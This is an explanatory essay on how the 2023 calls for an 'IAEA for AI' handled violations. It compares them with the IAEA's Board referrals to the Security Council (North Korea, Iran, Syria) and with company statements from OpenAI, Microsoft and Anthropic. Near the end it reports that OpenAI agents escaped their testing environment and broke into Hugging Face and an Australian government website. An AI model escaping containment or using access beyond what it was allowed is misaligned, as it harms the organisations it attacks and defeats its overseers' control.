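# What the 2023 Calls for an "IAEA for AI" Said About Violations

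## What a noncompliance provision does, and how the IAEA's works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes civilian uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it, and admits inspectors who compare the accounts with what they find on site. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires every party except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. A 35-state Board of Governors makes the agency's main decisions, and a Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, runs its staff.

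In 2023 several groups of writers called for a similar international agency for artificial intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist, made the case in *The Economist* on 18 April. On 22 May, three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. In July, Lewis Ho and co-authors surveyed possible institutions, including an Advanced AI Governance Organization. In August, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states. Campaigners and researchers who wanted to stop or cap the largest training runs published treaty proposals in October and November.

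An agency's power to act against a violator depends on its noncompliance provision, the part of a treaty or proposal that sets out what happens after a breach is discovered and who acts. The process can be divided into four steps. Detection means that somebody learns of the breach, through reports, audits or inspections. A finding of noncompliance is a formal decision by an authorized body that a party has broken its obligations. That body then either decides on a response itself or makes a referral, which hands the finding to another body that can respond. The consequence is whatever penalty the violator suffers, or whatever compels it to comply.

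Inspectors and engineers detect violations, diplomats vote on whether a violation occurred, and governments with money, markets or armies impose the consequences. Because different people handle each step, a proposal can describe inspections in detail without saying what happens afterward. A reader who sees "IAEA" may assume the rest from what they remember of the sanctions on Iran, though the IAEA's own procedure may not justify that assumption.

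### From the inspectors to the Board

The relevant texts are the agency's founding treaty, called the Statute, and the safeguards agreement that each state concludes with the agency. For NPT parties, that agreement follows a model from the early 1970s.

The early stages are informal. Inspectors who find a discrepancy ask the state to explain it. Many discrepancies have ordinary explanations, and the questions stop there. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's institute for disarmament research, describes several steps in which the agency seeks clarification before its staff take their concerns to the Board.

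If the answers are unsatisfactory, Article XII.C of the Statute applies. The inspectors must report any noncompliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that noncompliance has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and report it to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board decides by a majority of the members present and voting, so abstentions do not count, and no state has a veto.

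A case can reach the Security Council in two other ways. Article III.B.4 of the IAEA Statute requires the agency to notify the Council whenever the agency's work raises questions within the Council's competence, even if no one has proved a breach. The model safeguards agreement covers a state that keeps inspectors out. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that the state has not diverted material, it may make the same reports as under Article XII.C, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

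Anyone designing an agency for AI would want something like this last clause, because it makes a refusal of access enough for a finding. Otherwise, a state could escape a finding by keeping inspectors from seeing the evidence they need. However, the safeguards agreement only permits the Board to report ("may"), while Article XII.C requires it to ("shall").

Even the word "shall" leaves the Board a good deal of discretion, because the Statute doesn't define noncompliance or set a deadline for the report. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the agency's safeguards department, complained in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that after more than 35 years of the model agreement nobody could say how noncompliance differed from a minor reporting oversight, or who decided. He pointed to South Korea and Egypt, which had both failed to declare nuclear experiments. The Board discussed both cases in 2004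 and 2005 but reported neither to the Security Council. In practice, the Board has to report a case only once a majority of its members is willing to call it "noncompliance". It has done so for six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

The agency has some penalties of its own. If a state fails to correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may direct the agency or its members to reduce or stop their assistance to the state, and it may call for the return of nuclear materials and equipment they supplied. Under Article XIX, the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, may also suspend the state from the rights and privileges of membership if the Board recommends it and two thirds of the members present and voting approve.

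These are the agency's only penalties. It cannot fine a state, seize material, close a plant or impose a trade embargo. The penalties also depend on the state needing the agency's help. That made sense in the 1950s, when the drafters expected the agency to be a large supplier of nuclear material, but a state with its own uranium and engineers loses little. In June 1994, the Board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later.

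### What the Security Council may do, and what can stop it

Any consequence therefore has to come from elsewhere, and under the Statute that is the Security Council. The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Unlike any other body in the procedure, the Council can order measures under the UN Charter that bind every UN member, including economic sanctions and, at the extreme, military force.

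The Security Council has no duty to act when the IAEA reports a case to it. Its members decide whether the situation threatens international peace, and they may then order measures, recommend them, or do nothing. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed.

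The Council can take up a nuclear programme without a referral from the Board, and any UN member can bring a dispute to the Council. A referral adds a technical record from inspectors that a majority of the Board's governments have publicly accepted. This makes it more awkward for the Council to do nothing, though it still can.

The veto is a particular problem for AI because nearly all the companies that train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) are in the United States and China, both permanent members of the Security Council. A referral system copied from the IAEA would be weakest in cases involving those two countries, which are the cases most likely to come up.

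### North Korea, Iran and Syria

The Board has made few referrals. The table covers the four that matter most here and gives the Board's vote on each as numbers for, against and abstaining.

| Referral | Board vote | China and Russia on the Board | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1 April 1993 | 28–2–4 | China against, Russia for | Asked North Korea to reconsider; no sanctions |
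| Iran, 4 February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Both for | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, 9 June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Both against | One closed discussion; no action |
| Iran, 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Both against | One open meeting by mid-November; no new measures |

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and within months the agency's samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had declared. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked to inspect two undeclared sites that looked like stores of nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in noncompliance and referred the case to the Security Council in a single resolution. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The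 Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its obligations, but imposed no penalty.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, after talks with the United States. In October 1994 the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. When that agreement collapsed, North Korea left the NPT, and the Board referred it to the Council again in February 2003. The Council imposed nothing for more than three years. It imposed its first broad sanctions on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

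People who describe the IAEA as able to enforce its rules usually have Iran in mind. In 2002 an opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, and three years of inspections uncovered many undeclared activities. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, but did not refer the case to the Security Council until it passed a separate resolution on 4 February 2006. In July the Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. Iran continued, and on 23 December the Council voted unanimously for sanctions.

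All four steps worked here, and the Council kept tightening the sanctions until 2010. Even so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), Iran did not comply with most of the provisions of the Council's resolutions. Iran did accept a set of limits in the nuclear deal of July 2015, nine years after the referral, in exchange for relief from sanctions. Most people would say the sanctions were a large part of the reason Iran negotiated.

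**Syria.** In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the desert. Syria said the building had nothing to do with nuclear work, cleared the site and gave inspectors little help. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, which Syria should have declared. In June the Board found Syria in noncompliance and referred it to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting against both steps. The Council discussed the matter behind closed doors in July but never acted. There was no longer a reactor to stop, which made it easier for the Council not to act.

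How China and Russia vote on a referral at the Board is a fair guide to what the Security Council does next. Sanctions followed when both voted for the referral, and the Council took no action when both voted against it. In the North Korean case, China voted against the referral and then allowed a Council resolution that carried no penalties. Four cases are thin evidence for a statistical pattern, but the mechanism is clear. Either country can be outvoted on the Board and then veto a resolution in the Council.

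### Iran since June 2025

The latest case shows how slow the procedure can be. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in noncompliance, this time for failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Nineteen states voted for the resolution and three against. The Saudi Gazette reported that eleven abstained and two did not vote. The Board used every route available to it. It found that Iran was in noncompliance under Article XII.C, that the agency could not rule out diversion, and that the matter raised questions for the Security Council. But it put off the report and promised to settle the "timing and content" later. MyJoyOnline carried diplomats' explanation at the time that a referral would take a second resolution, as it had in 2005 and 2006.

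Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. The dates do not show that the finding led to the strikes, since operations on that scale take much longer than a day to prepare. The strikes led Iran to suspend its cooperation with the agency, and it has kept inspectors away from the bombed facilities ever since. Over the same period, inspectors have not seen Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

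The Board passed another resolution in November 2025, demanding information that Iran did not provide, and a further one on 10 June 2026. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026) reports that the June vote was 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions, and that the sponsors left out a referral although Western officials had discussed one. In the June text (IAEA, 2026), the Board recalled its finding from the year before but still did not send it to the Council.

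The referral passed on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding, compared with a little over four months in 2005 and 2006. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the resolution, and the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) lists thirteen more governments as co-sponsors. According to wording quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), the Board asked Grossi to report the new resolution and the earlier ones to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. His latest report on Iran went with them, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution.

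The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action on the referral unlikely, and cites a joint statement in which Russia, China and Iran denied that the referral had any legal basis. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic for the same reason. The Arms Control Association article dates the finding of noncompliance to June 2026, but the Board's own resolutions put it in June 2025.

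Two Council votes that autumn had the same count but different results, because permanent members can veto a draft resolution but not a procedural motion. On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend for a year the mandate of a panel of experts who were to monitor existing sanctions on Iran. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that eleven members voted for the draft, Russia and China voted against, and Somalia and Pakistan abstained. The draft had two more votes than it needed, but the vetoes defeated it. On 27 October the Council voted on whether to hold a meeting about the referral. Tabnak's *مخالفت روسیه و چین با برگزاری نشست شورای امنیت علیه ایران* (2026), a Persian-language report from Iran's state news agency, again gives the count as 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions. This vote was procedural, so it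 passed. Grossi came to the meeting and asked Iran for access, but the Council adopted nothing.

Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that by 19 November inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites and that the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only once attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Whether or not this excuses Iran, it makes the case a poor test of referral on its own, because a state under bombardment has reasons to hide its uranium that the IAEA cannot remove.

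### Sanctions that a veto could not stop

Iran was already under UN sanctions again when the Board made its referral. The Council had suspended its sanctions in 2015 as part of the nuclear deal, and they returned through a mechanism in the deal called snapback. Any of the deal's main parties could complain that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would restore the sanctions instead of blocking them.

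France, Germany and the United Kingdom made the complaint in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed in September, and the IAEA Board treated the old measures as applying again from 28 September in its November resolution (IAEA 2025). Russia and China would have vetoed new sanctions in 2025, but they could not veto the return of the old ones because they had agreed to this procedure ten years earlier, when they wanted the deal.

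This is at best a partial remedy. Russia and China deny that the complaint was valid and say that the sanctions lapsed permanently in October 2025. The Council committee that should oversee the sanctions had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). It also had no chair, and The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the two governments rejected all eight experts whom the UN had proposed for the monitoring panel. The British ambassador insisted that the sanctions remained "fully in force, binding on each and every UN member state". She may well be right in law, but sanctions are carried out by banks, ports and customs offices, and governments that reject the sanctions will not ask theirs to do much.

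Snapback shows that drafters can settle the consequence of a breach in advance, while the parties still want something from each other, instead of leaving it to a vote afterward. The 2023 proposals could have set consequences in advance too.

### Why the last step matters: a toy calculation

A small piece of arithmetic shows how much depends on the consequence. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a government or a firm is considering a violation that would be worth $G$ to it. Inspectors detect the violation with probability $p_d$. If they do, a consequence follows with probability $p_c$, and it costs the violator $L$. A violator that simply weighs expected gain against expected loss holds back only if

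$$p_d \times p_c \times L > G$$

Let the gain be 10 and the loss 40, and let the inspectors be very good, with a 0.9 chance of detection. The violation is then unattractive only if

$$p_c > \frac{10}{0.9 \times 40} \approx 0.28$$

So the violator has to believe that it has more than about a one in four chance of facing consequences once caught. The next table shows how this minimum changes with the quality of the inspections.

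| Chance of detection | Chance of a consequence needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 |

Raising the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly halves the chance of a consequence needed to deter a violation. The bottom row shows the limit of what better inspections can do. If the violator puts the chance of a consequence at 0.2, even inspectors who never miss anything produce an expected loss of only 8, against a gain of 10. If it puts the chance at zero, the left side of the inequality is zero however good the inspectors are, so spending money on better detection deters nobody.

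The model leaves out the harm that exposure itself can do, as when customers leave, allies complain, and a secret advantage stops being secret. If that harm outweighs the gain from violating, a proposal can do without a formal penalty. The model also leaves out that other states may act on their own, as Israel and the United States did in Iran, and a would-be violator will consider that too. So $p_c$ covers more than what a treaty provides, although a drafter can control only the treaty's part.

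$p_c$ differs from state to state, which an average over all states would hide. A small state without a patron on the Security Council might reasonably estimate it at a half. For a permanent member or a close ally of one, the chance of a penalty from the Council is close to zero, and both the violator and the Council's members know this.

### A hypothetical violation

A hypothetical case helps show what a proposal lacks. Suppose that an agreement on AI sets a compute threshold, so that special rules apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and that an agency has the right to inspect data centres. A firm in a member state secretly trains a model with three times that amount. It tells neither the agency nor its own government, and it records the work as several dozen small, unrelated jobs. Some months later, inspectors find that the data centre used far more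 electricity than those jobs would have needed, and they trace the difference to a single training run. (OpenAI suggested in its 2023 post that an agency could track compute and energy.) By then the training is over, the model's weights (the numbers that the training produced) are on the firm's servers, and its staff are already using the model.

If an AI agency detected a violation and followed the IAEA's procedure, its inspectors would report to the director, who would report to a board of governments, and the board would vote. A finding of noncompliance would name the state, not the firm, because the state is the party to the agreement. The board would call on the state to correct the violation and would report the case to the Security Council. In the meantime, it could withhold any help the agency gives that state.

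Much would then depend on the state's own government. If the government had not known about the new model, it could send in the police under its own law, and the rest of the procedure would hardly matter. The hard case is a government that wants to keep the model. The matter would then go to the UN Security Council, where the outcome would depend on whether the state is a permanent member or has an ally that is one.

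Correcting a violation is harder to define for a trained model than for nuclear material. A state can declare nuclear material and let inspectors weigh and seal it, but a model is a file that anyone with access can copy in an afternoon. The agreement would have to settle whether the firm must delete the weights, hand them over, or submit the model to the safety tests it avoided, and how inspectors could confirm that no copy remained.

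## Company statements: powers to inspect and restrict, with no stated penalty

An international agency would first inspect the companies that train frontier AI, so it matters what they were willing to accept. The best-known company statement is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The post has fewer than a thousand words, with one paragraph on the agency. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any mental work a person can.

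### The authority's powers, clause by clause

The authority OpenAI proposes would cover any "effort", meaning a project or company, above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The IAEA's rules bind states, so an authority over developers would differ from the IAEA more than the comparison suggests. International inspectors may enter a data centre in Texas or Hangzhou only if American or Chinese law allows it, so the host government would have to act first and could later change its mind.

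The authority in OpenAI's post could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards". These are all powers to detect violations. A test shows whether a model passed, and at the IAEA a result like that only starts the procedure. The post describes no board or vote, and it gives nobody the job of formally deciding whether a developer has broken the rules. OpenAI may have assumed that whoever ran the test would also decide. That would be quicker than a vote of 35 governments, but those governments would have to give technical staff a decision they have kept for themselves in the nuclear case.

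The authority could also "place restrictions on degrees of deployment and levels of security", which goes beyond the IAEA's powers. The IAEA publishes guidance on guarding nuclear material but leaves the guarding to states, and it cannot tell a country to run a reactor at half power. A restriction could also work as a penalty. If a model failed its safety tests, the authority might limit access to a few hundred researchers, and the developer would lose the revenue from a public release.

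But a restriction affects a developer only if the developer obeys it. The authority OpenAI proposed could order the firm in the hypothetical case above to stop using its secret model. If the firm carried on, the list includes nothing else the authority could try. The list ends in "etc.", so OpenAI did not rule out penalties, but it didn't propose any.

OpenAI's proposed authority may "require" an audit, but the post also leaves out what happens when a developer refuses an inspection. It has no counterpart to the IAEA clause that makes a refusal of access sufficient grounds for a report, and it does not mention the UN or the Security Council. Some later writers supplied the missing steps.

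The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* said the agency would "enforce security standards", but OpenAI had written only that the agency would test for compliance.

OpenAI's proposal is also in tension with its reason for not trying to stop superintelligence altogether. OpenAI argues that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. But an authority over every effort above a threshold would also have to find hidden efforts. OpenAI says that tracking compute and energy "could go a long way". If so, the same tracking would help to police a ban. One could reply that developers have less reason to hide from an authority that lets them continue under supervision, but this is less true once the authority restricts something they badly want to do.

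### A cap with "backing power", and a voluntary first step

Two passages in the post come closer to enforcement. In the first, OpenAI describes two ways the leading developers could coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or "we could collectively agree" to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, "with the backing power of a new organization" like the proposed authority.

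It isn't clear whether "we" means the companies, their governments or everyone. "Backing power" is vaguer still. It could mean that the organization checks on each developer so that the others can trust the agreement, or that it forces a developer to slow down. The only powers OpenAI lists for the organization are to inspect, audit, test and restrict, which fit the first reading better.

A cap on growth would need the second kind of power, because cheating becomes more valuable the longer it lasts. Suppose the cap lets capability grow by half each year on some agreed index, but one company secretly doubles its own each year. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has an index good enough for this.) Starting from 1, the cheating company reaches 2 after one year while its rivals reach 1.5, so it is a third ahead. After two years it is at 4 and they are at 2.25, a lead of nearly 80 per cent.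 The gain from the violation, $G$ in the earlier calculation, therefore grows the longer inspectors take to find it, and the penalty has to grow too.

The one built-in consequence of breaking an agreement between competitors is that the others can stop complying too. Once they discover the violation, they drop the cap and try to catch up. But the violator keeps its head start, and everyone loses the slower pace the agreement was meant to secure, which would hardly bother a company that never wanted a cap.

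The second passage suggests that companies could first voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency "might one day require", and that individual countries could then implement the rules. A company that abandons a voluntary commitment may risk little beyond its reputation, although in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving consumers if it breaks a public promise. The companies could add a penalty by contract, for instance by letting their cloud providers suspend a training run that failed an audit. However, an agreement between rivals to hold back their products might violate competition law.

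National implementation is the more important step because it would bring in courts, fines and police. OpenAI does not list these, but laws normally come with some means of enforcement, so the sequence implies that each government would enforce the rules within its own territory. This would deal with a firm that deceives its government, but not with a government that protects the firm or never passes the law. OpenAI wrote only that countries "could" implement the rules.

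### Altman's testimony to the Senate

Altman did endorse a penalty six days before the post, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power stations, which nobody in the United States may build without a licence. He wanted an agency that could also take the licence away, so that a company would have to behave or go out of business. Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

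Later Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would first create an agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and can withdraw the licence. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's control, and independent experts to audit the results. Under this plan, testers and auditors would detect a breach, and the agency would judge it and could withdraw the developer's licence. If the developer ignored the loss of its licence, the agency could go to an American court.

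Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences because of what AI might become, not because of what the models of 2023 could do. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needs a licence, but that he preferred a threshold based on dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Christina Montgomery of IBM said at the same hearing that she did not think the country needed an agency for the technology as such, and argued for rules on particular uses of AI.

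Altman was much less specific about the international level. Senator Richard Durbin pointed out that a US agency could not control what came from abroad, and asked Gary Marcus how an international authority could get the power to regulate everyone fairly. Marcus said this was probably over his pay grade. Altman then conceded that a call for a global body "sounds naive", but cited the IAEA as a precedent. He argued that such a body might work because few companies make competitive AI chips, the supply chain is narrow, and the United States has power over the firms involved. The United States could therefore, he said, set standards that other countries "would need to collaborate with".

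This is the closest Altman came to naming an international consequence. If other countries would *need* to cooperate, they would presumably lose something by refusing, most obviously access to chips. The United States had already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so it had a way to do this. But Altman did not propose withholding chips from a country that broke the rules, or explain who would decide whether a country had broken them. When Graham asked about China, Altman answered that the arrangement "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as the standards and controls had global effect.

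Some press reports combined the domestic and international ideas. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), Altman proposed "a U.S. or global agency" that could take a licence away. The article quotes from his answer to Kennedy, who had been asking about regulation by Congress. In that answer, Altman referred to "a new agency" and did not mention a global one.

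In the following weeks, Altman toured the world and kept citing the IAEA as an example. In Abu Dhabi in June, according to the Associated Press, he presented it as a case of the world agreeing on guard rails for a very dangerous technology. That is a fair description of the agreement, but it omits North Korea, which rejected the guard rails and left. The table shows the three arrangements he proposed in May.

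| | US licensing agency | US-led international standards | International authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where he proposed it | Senate, 16 May | Senate, 16 May | OpenAI's post, 22 May |
| Whom it would cover | Developers above a threshold | Other countries and their developers | Developers above a threshold |
| Who decides that there is a breach | The agency | Left open | Left open |
| Consequence | Loss of the licence | Perhaps loss of access to chips | Limits on deployment and security |
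| Who makes it stick | The US government | By implication, the US government | Left open |

### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, published its own plan, *Governing AI* (2023), on 25 May 2023. In it, the company's president, Brad Smith, called for a new government agency to regulate the most capable general-purpose models. Developers would need licences for these models, and the operators of the data centres that train and run them would have obligations. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reports that the data centres would need licences as well. Smith wanted a national agency. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* quotes him as saying, "We would benefit from a new agency here in the United States."

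A licence implies a penalty even when none is stated, because an agency that grants licences can normally refuse them. Microsoft also proposed requiring operators to build "safety brakes" into AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. These systems could run only in licensed data centres able to apply the brakes. Smith intended this as protection against accidents, but it would also help with violations, since whoever runs the data centre can stop a model without the developer's consent.

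Microsoft also borrowed an idea from banking, where firms must check who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. Providers of AI services would do the same for sensitive uses. Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers, so the regulator would have overseen the company while also relying on it as one of its main helpers. This is probably unavoidable if regulators want to act through data centres, but they would depend on Microsoft to report on some of its best customers, including OpenAI.

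Internationally, Microsoft emphasized making national rules compatible. *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* recommends that the European Union and the United States keep working to align their frameworks. It also suggests that European public bodies could require suppliers to show, through outside audits, that they meet international standards. A supplier that failed would lose government contracts, a modest but real consequence that governments could impose without a treaty.

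Google's statements were more general. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI would need regulation, including treaties between countries. The only penalties he specified were domestic consequences for people who make harmful deepfakes (fabricated videos of real people). In July, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published a post presenting the paper by Ho and co-authors. The post describes the Advanced AI Governance Organization as a body that would set standards, help governments implement them and possibly monitor compliance. Because the post summarises research, it would be unfair to treat it as Google's negotiating position.

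### Whether the companies should have named a penalty

OpenAI's choice not to name a penalty is defensible. It called its post "initial thinking", and companies do not write treaties. Governments would have to negotiate, fund and apply any penalty, including to one another, and OpenAI would have looked absurd telling the United States and China how to punish each other.

The history of nuclear diplomacy gives this defence some support. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an international atomic authority and insisted on swift punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and it failed. In December 1953 President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal for an agency that would hold nuclear material and put it to peaceful use. He left penalties for later, and told the UN General Assembly that the agency could begin without the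 suspicions that a full system of worldwide inspection would arouse. His proposal led to the IAEA, and diplomats worked out the reporting procedure in its Statute over the next three years. The Cold War had changed a good deal between the two proposals, so the comparison doesn't prove much, but it does show that an opening statement can be useful without a penalty.

An agency that cannot punish anyone, however, places little burden on the companies that propose it. OpenAI set its threshold for oversight well above the systems it was selling. It thought society's existing approaches suited those systems and warned against applying similar standards to technology far below the threshold. So the company was asking for a new agency to strictly oversee products that the company did not yet have, and it received credit for this straight away. GeekWire notes that Altman had won praise for his "proactive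 approach" at the Senate hearing.

The post's short length also doesn't fully explain why it states no penalty. Altman had accepted in one sentence that an American agency should be able to take away a company's licence. The post could have said just as briefly that a developer which refuses an inspection should lose access to new chips, or that its government should answer for the refusal. Admittedly, Graham had suggested the licence penalty, and it was easy for Altman to agree with a senator about a law that Congress might never pass.

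I think the defence works for May 2023 but weakens with time. OpenAI raised the subject when few governments were discussing it, and it was reasonable to let governments respond. The companies have had three years since then to say what should happen to a violator.

### What the companies have said since

Altman has returned to the IAEA comparison at least once in 2026, in a February speech at an AI summit in India. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, he suggested that the world may need coordination mechanisms like the IAEA to manage the risks. The summary mentions no penalty or enforcer. In April he rewrote OpenAI's principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more political in tone than the company's 2018 charter. Such principles bind at most the company itself, and only while it keeps them.

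Altman came closer to naming a penalty in July, in an article for the *Financial Times*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a forum, led by the United States, that would set standards, provide impartial analysis of risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Presumably, the United States and its companies would cut off access for a country that broke the rules.

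This resembles the IAEA's power to withdraw its help and has the same weakness. It works on countries that need American AI, but it does little to China, which trains its own frontier models, and nothing to an American company that breaks the rules at home. Countries that lose access may also find a substitute. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Clément Delangue, co-founder of the AI model host Hugging Face, told the Security Council in September that his firm had used a Chinese model to defend itself against a cyberattack because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

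Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main American rival, Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. The news agency ANI lists three steps from the essay: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. This could greatly improve detection, because evaluators inside a company would see far more than visiting inspectors. They would still need to report to someone who can act, and coordination on pace raises the same problem as OpenAI's 2023 cap.

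On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Most of these measures concern detection, but the agreements on biological weapons would create an obligation that a state could break. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits the weapons and lets any party complain to the Security Council about a breach, but it has no inspectors. Amodei's proposals would supply some of the missing verification. In the press accounts, he did not ask the Council to commit to a response to a breach.

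According to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He said governments accountable to their people had to shape those decisions, and that internationally "this will require cooperation". The reported remarks include no penalty or enforcer.

He could have applied one to a case at hand. OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, carried out the cyberattack that Delangue described. They had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. On the same day, The Indian Express reports, the Australian prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. Amodei's reporting system would have recorded both incidents. The authority that OpenAI described in 2023 could have inspected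 the company and restricted its models. If OpenAI had resisted, Australia would have had to turn to the US government.

Amodei also pledged that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, but said that the risks were too big for one company to manage. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. He told the Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because the companies' own choices had created it. If he is right, the companies could also choose to propose penalties for themselves without waiting for a treaty.

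A treaty looks unlikely for now. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that the Council and similar bodies should share best practices and should not be "establishing a global regulatory scheme". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cooperation across borders. In 2023 Altman had counted on American power over chips and companies to bring other countries into an international system, but by September 2026 the American government opposed building one.

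## Op-eds: an agency proposed, the choice of enforcement left open

Most people who called for an international AI agency in newspapers and magazines in 2023 did not run AI companies, so they could propose penalties that would not apply to them. But they had little space and used most of it to argue that the world needed an agency.

### Marcus and Reuel's two models

In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, Marcus and Reuel asked for a "global, neutral, non-profit" body to look for governance and technical solutions. Governments, large technology companies, non-profits, academics and "society at large" would guide and support it. They gave three examples of its work. It would consider what to do when people use chatbots for tasks nobody has checked them for, such as judging job applicants. It would build tools to measure how much misinformation there is and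 how much of it comes from AI. It would also advise on new inventions such as AutoGPT, a program that let amateurs chain AI systems together so that some controlled others.

Marcus and Reuel mentioned penalties once, in their example about misinformation, where the agency could ask "how wide-scale spreading of misinformation might be penalised". The agency would study the question, and somebody else, presumably governments, would set the penalty and apply it to those who spread falsehoods. Marcus and Reuel did not say what would happen to a government or company that broke the agency's rules, and they did not mention the Security Council.

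Near the end, they offered as precedents the IAEA, which they described as having "inspection rights", and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, whose members make their own laws but take its advice. They called ICAO a softer model "with less focus on enforcement". They did not choose between the two, and wrote that getting to the right model would take time.

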